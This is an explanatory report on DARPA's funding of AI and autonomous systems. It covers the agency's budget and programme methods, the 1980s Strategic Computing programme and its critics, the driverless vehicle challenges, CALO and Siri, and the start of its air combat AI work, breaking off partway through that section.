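# DARPA's funding of autonomous and AI systems, its critics and its oversight

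## What is DARPA and how does it fund research?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research on new technology for the US military. It is part of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War. DARPA has funded work on artificial intelligence since the 1960s. Its programmes now include work on aircraft, ships and groups of software agents that act with little human direction.

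The agency was founded in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* attributes the agency's founding to the shock of Sputnik and a need to fund promising ideas that would take longer than usual to develop. It was first called the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and "Defense" was added in 1972.

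DARPA now states its mission as creating "technological surprise for U.S. national security", and describes its existence as a commitment that the country will never again suffer such a surprise. Both aims require DARPA to find out what is possible before a rival does, which gives it a reason to work on almost any technology a rival might build, whether or not the United States plans to use it.

DARPA counts among its successes precision weapons, stealth aircraft, the internet, GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices and early investment in mRNA vaccines. This list can't be used to calculate a fair success rate because it omits failures, and the agency expects many of its projects to fail. In the 2020 edition of its overview of DARPA, the Congressional Research Service described a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure.

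DARPA's staff choose research projects and pay others to carry them out, mostly universities, companies and government laboratories. The agency runs no laboratories of its own. Its six technical offices cover biological technologies, defence sciences, information innovation, microsystems, strategic technology and tactical technology. Several offices fund work on AI and autonomy, which is one reason the total cost of that work is hard to calculate.

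Both of DARPA's leaders have worked on autonomous or AI systems. Stephen Winchell, director since May 2025, previously led the AI and autonomy portfolio at another Pentagon research office and was chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to put AI to military use. Rob McHenry, the deputy director, once ran DARPA's work on uncrewed ships. Their superior is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that DARPA and five other technology offices now came under his leadership, according to the hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He had also cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, one of which is applied AI.

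### A programme from idea to handover

DARPA distributes most of its money through programmes, each run by a programme manager hired for a few years, often from a university, a company or the armed forces. The manager designs the programme, chooses the teams and can end their funding. For example, a manager might want small drones that can search a collapsed building without a pilot or a satellite signal.

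The manager first has to persuade the head of the office and the director. DARPA has long used a set of questions for this, named after George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s. The manager has to explain in plain words what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today and where that falls short, what is new in the approach, and who will care if it works. Heilmeier also wanted to know the cost, the duration, and the midway and final tests that would show success. These tests become the programme's targets.

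Once the programme is approved, DARPA publishes a solicitation, usually a Broad Agency Announcement, that sets out the problem and the targets but leaves the method open. One team might propose drones that navigate by laser, another might use cameras and a learned model of what rooms look like, and a third might send in a dozen cheap machines and expect to lose half. Reviewers grade the proposals, and the manager can then fund several with competing approaches, since nobody yet knows which will work.

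The contracts divide the work into phases with numerical targets. For example, a drone might have to map an empty floor in 20 minutes with errors under half a metre in phase one, then do so in smoke in half the time in phase two. In phase three, several drones might have to search a real building while soldiers watch. At the end of each phase, the manager compares the results with the targets. The manager might cut five teams to three and then one, or stop the whole programme because no team came close. Unlike a typical university grant, which runs to its end date whatever the results, DARPA funding can end halfway through if a team misses a target.

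The method has a weakness: teams work towards whatever the manager chose to measure. If the targets cover speed and accuracy but not how the drone behaves when its camera fails, teams have little reason to spend money on camera failure. The safety of a DARPA system therefore depends a good deal on the targets its manager set at the start.

A DARPA programme ends after a few years even when it succeeds. The agency aims to prove that something can work, then needs a military service or a company to take the result further, a step known as transition. Often neither does, partly because a service plans its budget well ahead and a finished prototype can arrive in a year when nobody has set money aside for it. This gap is known in the field as the valley of death, and DARPA spends some money on bridging it. *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization*, from Forecast International,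 described a scheme, with $25 million for fiscal 2026, that pairs the agency's researchers with experienced business leaders to bring results to market sooner.

When transition works, a research project can become a weapon. McHenry started DARPA's programme for the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA calls "a foundational breakthrough in autonomous weapons". The Navy took it over as a programme of record, giving the missile its own place in its long-term plans and budget.

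### Prizes and small awards

DARPA also tests ideas more cheaply through open competitions, called challenges, with prizes of up to $10 million. Entrants cover their own costs, and the agency pays only for a result instead of funding the work in advance. Challenges also attract people who would never submit a defence proposal. DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s worked this way.

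DARPA makes small awards, called seedlings, before a programme exists. The agency says they are meant to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A manager who thinks the drone idea might be impossible can pay one group for a few months to find out before asking for a full programme. Another kind of award, the exploration, shortens the time between an idea and a contract. DARPA also takes part in the federal schemes that reserve research money for small businesses, and it put $130 million into one of them in fiscal 2025.

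### The budget stages

The Pentagon sorts its research money into numbered stages, and DARPA works in the first three. Basic research (6.1) is done to gain knowledge without a particular product in mind, such as why a neural network misreads an image after someone changes a few pixels. Applied research (6.2) uses that knowledge to meet a military need, such as recognising vehicles from the air in bad weather. Advanced technology development (6.3) combines the parts and tests them, perhaps by flying the recognition software on a test aircraft. From 6.4 onwards, the work is prototyping and engineering for a system that a military service intends to field.

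Apart from management costs, everything in DARPA's own budget falls in the first three stages of research and development. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the line-by-line research budget that the Pentagon sends to Congress, lists nothing for DARPA at 6.4, 6.5 or 6.7, the stages in which the services develop and upgrade their equipment.

| DARPA budget, $ million | 2026 enacted | 2026 with one-time money | 2027 requested |
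|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 345 | 358 | 388 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 1,738 | 2,083 | 2,099 |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 2,109 | 2,219 | 2,439 |
| Management support | 129 | 129 | 113 |
| Total | 4,322 | 4,789 | 5,039 |

Most DARPA work ends before a weapon enters formal development. A military service must still decide that it wants the weapon, find the money, engineer it for production and test it, and many projects never get that far. Some early work is nonetheless close to use. Nearly half of the 2027 request is for 6.3, where teams build and fly full-size demonstrators, and the anti-ship missile began as a DARPA project of this kind.

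In fiscal 2025 DARPA had about $4.4 billion, or 3 per cent of the $143.7 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives for all Pentagon research and development. Its share of funding for the first three stages of research and development is much larger. Under the Pentagon's 2027 figures, DARPA would receive about a fifth of that money and more than a third of all applied research funding. A change of direction at DARPA can therefore shift what American defence researchers work on, even though the agency buys almost nothing that soldiers use.

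### What Congress has provided

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress enacted $4.322 billion for DARPA through the ordinary annual budget. The Pentagon planned to add $467 million from Public Law 119-21, which Congress passed in July 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The request for fiscal 2027 is $5.039 billion, which is 17 per cent above the ordinary 2026 budget and 5 per cent above the 2026 total including the planned addition.

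The comparison between 2026 and 2027 depends on whether it includes a separate fund for Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system. The Department of War lists $698 million for DARPA in that fund in 2026 and $174 million in 2027. With this money included, DARPA's total would fall from about $5.5 billion in 2026 to $5.2 billion in 2027.

Congress has not yet enacted the 2027 budget. According to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November 2026, and a stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December. A second stopgap looks likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a Republican member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who expected one to last until February or March. Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat,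 expected it to last into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*.

Stopgap spending bills hold agencies at their existing level of funding. They do not extend reconciliation money, as the Senate Appropriations Committee noted in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. For now, DARPA's yearly rate is therefore close to $4.3 billion, plus whatever remains of the one-time reconciliation money, and the $5.039 billion is still only a request.

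### What counts as autonomy

How much of this funding goes to autonomy depends on what counts as autonomy. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. A delivery drone has some autonomy if it can find its own way to an address and avoid a crane that was not on the map. Autonomy and AI overlap, but a system can have one without the other. A program that summarises reports uses AI but takes no action by itself, while a simple homing missile steers itself using fixed rules that few people would call AI.

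An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is essentially the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. One example is a munition that circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the first transmitter that matches its list. A person launches it and chooses the area, but no one chooses the specific radar it attacks.

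With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, software on a drone marks a vehicle as a possible target, but the drone does not fire until an operator gives the order. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it. A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches the screen, ready to switch it off. The gun is still an autonomous weapon under the definition, because it can fire without further action from the sailor. The sailor can stop a mistake only if there is time to notice it and act, and against a fast missile there may be only seconds.

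### How much goes to AI and autonomy

There is no definitive figure for DARPA's spending on AI research. The best official figure comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report that breaks down federal computing research by agency. It puts DARPA's AI research at $322.3 million in 2024 and an estimated $323.9 million in 2025, about 7 per cent of the agency's budget that year. The proposal for 2026 was lower, at $241.8 million, while proposed spending on electronics, which these figures show is a much larger area of DARPA funding than AI, rose from $731 million to just over $1 billion.

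The 7 per cent is best read as a minimum. The National Science and Technology Council also counts AI work within projects that are mainly about something else, but it lists none for DARPA. It shows no DARPA spending under robotics and autonomous systems either, which cannot be right because DARPA pays for uncrewed vessels. The omission must come from how DARPA labels its projects.

Secrecy also hides some of DARPA's spending. One classified project accounted for $974 million of the agency's 2026 request, according to Forecast International's reading of the budget documents. That is more than a fifth of what Congress then enacted for the whole agency. The public budget lines have also become harder to interpret. Until 2025, many of them named a technology, such as information and communications or electronics. The applied research lines that replaced them have titles like "Warfighting Performance"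 and "Access and Awareness", and outsiders cannot tell from these titles how much of the money goes to AI.

DARPA is a minor spender on military autonomy, even by a generous estimate. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a senior defence official said in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The request included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. Much of that money buys machines, so the total is a poor comparison for a research agency's budget. The closest match is the $1.2 billion for software that runs across all of these systems, and DARPA's proposed AI research for the same year came to about a fifth of that. The gap is widening. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for a single office, the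 Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is more than ten times DARPA's entire request.

Private spending is larger still. There is no official total, but the biggest American technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, much of it for AI, which is several times DARPA's entire budget. Senator Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat at the May 2026 hearing, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that private companies, not government-funded laboratories, were leading this wave of military technology. The Army's research chief, Chris Manning, said at the same hearing that his service planned to rely on commercial investment in autonomy. Michael reported agreements with nearly all the leading AI companies to run their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. When DARPA began funding AI, the field had hardly any private investors.

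## What did DARPA's AI funding produce from 1962 to the 2010s, and were its critics right?

DARPA began paying for AI research in October 1962, when J. C. R. Licklider arrived to run what became its Information Processing Techniques Office. Licklider was a psychologist who studied how people and computers could work together. His job was to improve computing for military command, and he counted AI as part of it. The armed forces went on to fund most American AI research, but they did not tie it to specific products until the 1980s, according to the 1989 article *Computing, research, and war*.

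### The first AI laboratories

Licklider's office funded institutions more than projects. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was mainly meant to let many people share one computer. It spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives (Fikes and Garvey, 2020, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*). Researchers at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University had similar freedom for 10 to 15 years, and their graduate programmes grew quickly. Allen Newell, who helped found AI research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled in 1984 that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

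One early result was Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building with DARPA money in 1966. Its planning program, STRIPS, kept a list of statements about the world, such as which room a box was in, and a list of actions, with the conditions each one required and the changes it would make. Given a goal, STRIPS looked for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true. To move a box next door, for example, it would plan for Shakey to reach the box before pushing it through the doorway. The method relied on nothing moving unless Shakey moved it. Fikes and Garvey judge it too limited for places with other agents, chance events or scarce resources, and a battlefield has all of these. The Shakey team also invented A*, a method of finding the shortest route, which navigation software and video games still use.

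DARPA set a more definite target for speech recognition. In 1971 it asked several groups for programs that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met this target in 1976, with 1,011 words, though only for cooperative speakers in a quiet room talking about a narrow subject. Licklider's old office had meanwhile funded the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet.

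Research on expert systems influenced DARPA's plans for the 1980s more than any other work. These programs imitate specialists by applying if-then rules that programmers collect from them. Stanford's Mycin, begun in 1972, diagnosed blood infections in this way. Two of its creators, Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe, later explained that the main weakness was that a program with only one kind of rule cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence or a definition. Prospector, a program for geologists, partly solved this problem by also storing which things belong to which class. If a geologist had already reported pyrites, Prospector did not ask about sulphides, because it had stored the fact that pyrites are sulphides.

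The loose funding did not last. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required military research to have a military purpose, and in the mid-1970s Heilmeier used his questions to press researchers to show who would use their results. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes DARPA under Heilmeier as taking a narrow view of its duty to its military customers. Robert Kahn took over Licklider's old office in 1979. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the main history of what DARPA did next, Kahn believed that the cuts of those years had left the country's computer researchers badly short of money. He wanted to rebuild the field, and needed a justification that would persuade Congress to fund the work.

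### The plan of October 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". DARPA had historically given about a tenth of its budget to computer science, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). The new programme was to build faster computers and better software for vision, speech and reasoning, and to demonstrate them in three military applications, one each for the Army, Air Force and Navy.

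To show why the armed forces needed this, DARPA told the story of a radar used in a recent war. It tracked aircraft automatically, and its designers had prepared it for evasive manoeuvres and decoys. The enemy owned the same model and found a way to beat it. Four aircraft approached together and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers took several days to recreate the situation at home, rewrite the software and fly it out to the radar sites. DARPA concluded that computers with fixed logic were of limited use in war and that the solution was a more adaptable computer.

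The Army's application was an autonomous land vehicle. In DARPA's example, it would cross up to 50 km of open country on a reconnaissance mission, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, steer round obstacles that were not on the map, check its position against landmarks and report what it found. DARPA estimated that navigation would take 6,500 rules, applied at a rate of 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The equipment had to fit into a space about the size of a household refrigerator and use less than a kilowatt.

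DARPA planned a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, a set of expert systems that would talk with the pilot, watch for faults and take over routine chores. If a wing was damaged, for example, the associate might adjust the controls to the sensitivity that pilot preferred. DARPA described it as a complement to the pilot, not a replacement. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, running perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed.

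DARPA proposed a battle management system for the Navy to use on an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The system would guess what the enemy intended, suggest courses of action, simulate each one and explain the likely results. After the commander chose one, the system would write and send the orders. DARPA estimated that it would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

Only $48 million of the $295 million planned for the first three years was for these military applications. Another $159 million was for the underlying technology, and most of the rest was for shared equipment and services. According to Roland and Shiman, this division reflected a disagreement between Kahn and his director, Robert Cooper. Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what applications it made possible. Cooper thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for specific products,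 so he insisted on the three applications.

Beyond the applications it had chosen, DARPA imagined "completely autonomous" land, sea and air vehicles that could carry out attack missions. It also gave defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme example of why better computers were needed. Such a defence would have to react so fast, DARPA wrote, that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. It acknowledged that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. President Reagan had proposed such a defence seven months earlier. The research effort that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which its opponents called Star Wars.

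### The critics' case

The best-organised opposition came from inside the computing profession. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of a mailing list on nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. Its co-founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, the computerised air defence system of the 1950s. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), members disagreed about whether to call military computing wrong or to say only that it would not work. The group's early leaders mostly chose the technical argument, on which they could speak as experts, and this makes their predictions easier to check.

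Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised the DARPA plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984, and again in an article reprinted in *Computers and People* (1985). They objected to automating decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, not to AI research or military projects as such. As they read it, DARPA's reasoning was circular. Faster battles force armies to rely on computers, but computers cannot handle surprises, so people have to make the decisions. People are too slow, so the army needs better computers. The three replied that in some circumstances there may be no reliable way to decide, with computers or with people.

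The critics' main technical argument was that an expert system without human experience might respond absurdly to anything its programmers had not considered. When you give a friend directions to your house, they wrote, you do not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because your friend can work it out from a lifetime of experience. Nobody can write all of that experience down as rules, because nobody knows in advance which part will matter. DARPA had used the radar story to argue for more capable machines, but the critics saw the same unpredictability as a reason not to rely on machines at all.

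The critics had evidence from the American missile warning system, which had reported attacks because of a rising moon, a flock of geese and a failing chip. Another time, an operator loaded a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated the exercise as real. Each time, people with common sense had enough time to work out that no attack was coming, but missile defence as DARPA proposed it would remove that time.

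The critics also feared that officials would trust the machines too much. They cited a Senate hearing of April 1984 at which Cooper and two other officials admitted that a computer might have to decide when to fire lasers at Soviet missiles. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and provoked a real attack. Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that he did not want Cooper running the programme. Cooper's answer was careless and proves little about policy, but he headed the agency that was about to spend $600 million on machine intelligence.

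### Parnas and missile-defence software

The argument that testing cannot reproduce a war came mainly from David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing. The New York Times (1985) reported that he remained a consultant to the Navy and said he did not object to weapons development in general.

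In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) began with how software differs from other engineering products. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test some loads and calculate the rest. Software works in separate steps, and changing one digit can completely change what a program does. A large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Computer hardware also has many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely, and software lacks this repetition.

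Large programs therefore become reliable through use, as people find errors and programmers correct them. Parnas wrote that programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes could be found on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Missile defence software would have to work the first time. Its designers could not know exactly how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own sensors and communication links would survive the first minutes. They could not test the software under realistic conditions, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct its errors.

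The usual methods of keeping a damaged system running would not help much either. Parnas had found that they worked only when engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not claim it was certain to fail. Trust mattered because a president who could not trust the shield would still need the missiles.

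### The defenders' reply

The programme had broad support among computer scientists, including colleagues of the critics at Xerox. One of them, Mark Stefik, judged it ambitious and "basically sound" in *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985. He also found it perhaps too tightly scheduled and not always well defined. According to Finn and DuPont, supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations.

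DARPA's planners expected to deal with surprises by using expert systems that could explain their reasoning and keep their knowledge in a form that people could change quickly. The systems would not need rules for every trick in advance. If a radar had used such a system, crews in the field might have added a rule about aircraft that split up, instead of waiting days for new software. This is a good answer when there is time to learn from the first failure, but it does not help with a nuclear attack, which may happen only once.

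John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked the critics in July 1985. In a letter, he accused scientists who called the missile-defence software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause (McCarthy, 1985). In notes from the same month, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he argued that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, but it answers only part of Parnas's case. Verification proves only that a program meets its specification. Parnas objected that the specification itself would depend on guesses about the enemy, which a proof cannot correct if they are wrong.

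Another defence was that the design could be simpler than Parnas assumed. At a debate at MIT in autumn 1985, Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, argued for a system of loosely connected parts, so that engineers could test each part and infer how the whole would behave. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who refused military work, took Parnas's side. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls that the national press covered the debate, and Bowyer (2002) later built a course on safety-critical software around Parnas's and Seitz's presentations. Seitz's approach would have made each part easier to test, but the parts would still have had to work together for the first time under attack, with some already destroyed.

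### What the programme delivered

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but dropped its support before they finished. One manager feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files, and found many of their best documents in former employees' attics and garages. Their verdict is mixed and varies by technology.

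The land vehicle fell far short of what DARPA had promised. At its first public demonstration, in 1985, it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 km/h. In 1987 it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at a similar speed. DARPA cancelled it. Roland and Shiman blame computer vision above all. The hardware could process millions of points in an image, but no program could reliably work out from them what lay ahead. Carnegie Mellon carried on with a series of research vehicles called NavLab. In 1995 one of them steered itself for 98 per cent of a drive of about 2,800 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes. NavLab was more capable than any autonomous vehicle of 1983, but it could not do what DARPA had promised for the land vehicle.

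DARPA also cancelled the pilot's associate, after it had yielded some useful components. The battle management program did better and produced two expert systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis. Expert systems as a whole were disappointing, as was vision. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose system that could combine different kinds of reasoning and serve many applications, but its contractors never built one. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals set in 1983 and had both military and commercial users.

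Much of the effort in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ended up going into faster computers. DARPA supported machines that divided a problem among many processors, including Thinking Machines' Connection Machine. They worked, but they were hard to program for most purposes, and Thinking Machines eventually failed as a hardware manufacturer. DARPA also paid for MOSIS, a service through which university researchers could have their own chip designs made. Roland and Shiman count it among the programme's clearest successes. After about 1990, a federal effort on supercomputers and networks absorbed what was left of Strategic Computing, which had by then cost about $1 billion. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history in Issues in Science and Technology, says the results were a long way from machine intelligence but that calling the programme a failure would be misleading.

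The best-known success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was not in the original plan. It helped the armed forces move troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War. Human planners wrote the transport plans, and DART checked whether the plans were feasible, for example whether enough aircraft were available on the right days. According to Fikes and Garvey, DART cut this check from four days to hours and was the first major operational use of AI by the armed forces.

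Sources disagree about which DARPA programme deserves credit for DART. Roland and Shiman list it among the applications that Strategic Computing added along the way, and repeat a claim that it alone justified everything the programme spent on AI. Fikes and Garvey attribute it to a later planning programme that DARPA ran with an Air Force laboratory. In either case, DART drew on years of DARPA-funded research, but the claim about its value is uncertain because a saving of a few days is hard to convert into dollars.

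### Were the critics right?

The critics were right about expert systems. Nobody managed to write down common sense as a set of rules, and the systems that depended on such rules did not become the adaptable machines DARPA had promised. But the programme was also poorly managed, and might have achieved more if it had been run better. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted. Key managers left after a year or two, and some teams waited for components that never arrived. The critics' argument was also limited to knowledge that people write down. Later AI systems learned from huge numbers of examples instead, and now handle many everyday situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

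Strategic Computing could not build the autonomous weapons that critics feared it would soon produce. The critics were wrong about timing more than about DARPA's intentions. The agency had written openly about autonomous attack missions in 1983, and in later decades it funded the anti-ship missile that it calls a breakthrough in autonomous weapons.

Many critics also suspected that Strategic Computing was a way to build the computers for Star Wars, Reagan's missile defence programme. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this. Cooper distrusted the missile defence effort and gave up $400 million of DARPA's budget to be rid of it. The two efforts also competed for money. When a deficit law forced spending cuts in the mid-1980s, Reagan protected missile defence, so programmes such as Strategic Computing lost more. The suspicion was still reasonable at the time, because DARPA had named missile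 defence as a possible use for its battle management technology.

Parnas's prediction was never tested directly because, as Jacky notes, the United States did not build the space-based shield. A much smaller system showed what he was worried about. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software made a tiny error in measuring time that grew the longer the computer ran, and after about 100 hours without a restart the radar was looking in the wrong part of the sky. The designers had not expected crews to leave the system on for so long. Programmers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

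The Patriot failure fit the pattern the critics had described, although Patriot was not a DARPA project and one failure does not prove that all such software is untrustworthy. The system was used in an unforeseen way, testing had missed an error, and the repair came from the field. The Army could correct its other batteries before the next attack, but a shield against a full nuclear strike would have had to work the first time.

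The record is less clear on the temptation to delegate decisions to machines. Cooper's answer to Biden shows that the temptation existed, but the systems the armed forces adopted left the decisions to people. DART checked plans that people had written, and the Navy's expert systems helped staff with planning and analysis. The Air Force later used a DARPA-funded scheduling program, the Barrel Allocator, to assign aircraft and crews. When there were too few aircraft for every mission, a human planner could relax a requirement that the software could not identify as unimportant. In all these uses, someone had time to notice a bad answer. This supports the critics' view that the danger lay in fast decisions with terrible consequences. It also supports the defenders, who expected military AI to be useful in roles far short of making such decisions.

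### The driving contests of 2004 to 2007

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles, this time through its prize challenges, after Congress set a goal in 2000 that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, often refused to continue a project unless an armed service set aside its own money for it, according to Good Science Project. The challenges needed no such commitment. The first two offered a prize for the fastest vehicle to finish a desert course without human help.

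| Contest | Course | Vehicles in the final | Finished | Best result | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Just over 7 miles | $1 million, not awarded |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 54 minutes | $2 million |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets | 11 | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes | $2 million |

The first race looked like a repeat of the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm got furthest, covering about 5 per cent of the course before it got stuck on an embankment. In the second race, nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 finalists went further than that. Stanford's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19 miles an hour, and two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within about 20 minutes of it. Five vehicles completed the course, four of them within the ten-hour limit.

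Stanley's success depended on learning to recognise drivable ground as it travelled. Lasers on its roof measured the ground just ahead to identify which parts were flat enough to drive on. The software learned what those parts looked like to the camera and searched for the same colours and textures further away, so Stanley could detect drivable ground far enough ahead to drive fast. It kept learning as the road changed from pale dust to dark gravel. Nobody had to write rules describing a desert road, a kind of task at which programmers in the 1980s had failed.

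The 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge, was harder because the vehicles had to deal with traffic. They shared the roads of a disused air force base in California with one another and with cars driven by people, and had to merge, park and take turns at junctions. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of entries from Stanford and Virginia Tech. The cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, but both finished.

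These results are impressive, but the conditions were easier than in a war. DARPA gave the desert teams a file of the route's coordinates shortly before the start, and the vehicles had GPS for most of the way. DARPA also required every vehicle to have an emergency stop that officials could trigger by radio. No one tried to deceive the vehicles, so the test did not include the problem in the radar story, an opponent who studies the machine and changes tactics.

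The car industry benefited most. Google hired several of the leading engineers and began a driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. That project became Waymo, which now runs robotaxi services in American cities. The Army fell far short of the one-third target by 2015.

### From CALO to Siri

DARPA also returned to the idea of a personal associate in a civilian form. In 2003, the year Congress cut off money for its Total Information Awareness surveillance research, the agency started a programme for software assistants that would learn from their users. SRI International, the renamed institute that had built Shakey, led some 300 researchers from universities and companies on the programme's largest project, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO). DARPA spent about $150 million on the programme over five years.

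CALO was meant for office work, with a military staff officer as the model user. It was meant to sort email, prepare documents for meetings, keep track of who had promised to do what, and improve by watching its user's habits. If a colleague cancelled an hour before a meeting, for example, CALO might judge whether that person was essential and suggest a substitute or a new time. The pilot's associate was also supposed to learn one person's preferences, but an office assistant could make mistakes without endangering anyone.

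SRI set up a separate company, Siri, in 2007 to turn some of this work into a product for mobile phones. Siri released its app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011. The first version was much simpler than CALO. It could book a restaurant table or find a film showing nearby by passing the request to existing web services, and it learned little about its user. DARPA had paid for much of the research and helped train some of the people behind Siri, while private investors and Apple paid to turn it into a product that millions of people could use.

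## How far have DARPA-funded aircraft, vehicles and ships come in acting alone?

DARPA-funded software can now fly a fighter jet in a mock dogfight, drive across open country without GPS and steer a ship across an ocean. People still choose the missions, and in the latest ground test a person had to approve any shot. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations with safety pilots or operators watching, which don't show how the machines would perform in a war.

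### Learning to dogfight in simulation

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to increase pilots' trust in AI. It chose dogfighting, combat between aircraft within sight of each other, because pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions. Before putting AI in an aircraft, DARPA held a contest in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran it for eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies.

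Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring a higher numerical reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how it worked. The agent set the throttle and the controls that roll, pitch and turn the aircraft 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d was the distance in feet, so an attack from 500 feet did five times as much damage as one from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet.

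Under these rules, an agent that moves its controls at random will rarely get an opponent into the cone, so it may never receive a reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers used expert knowledge of air combat to add smaller rewards for intermediate steps. They trained three programs for different parts of a fight and a fourth to choose among them.

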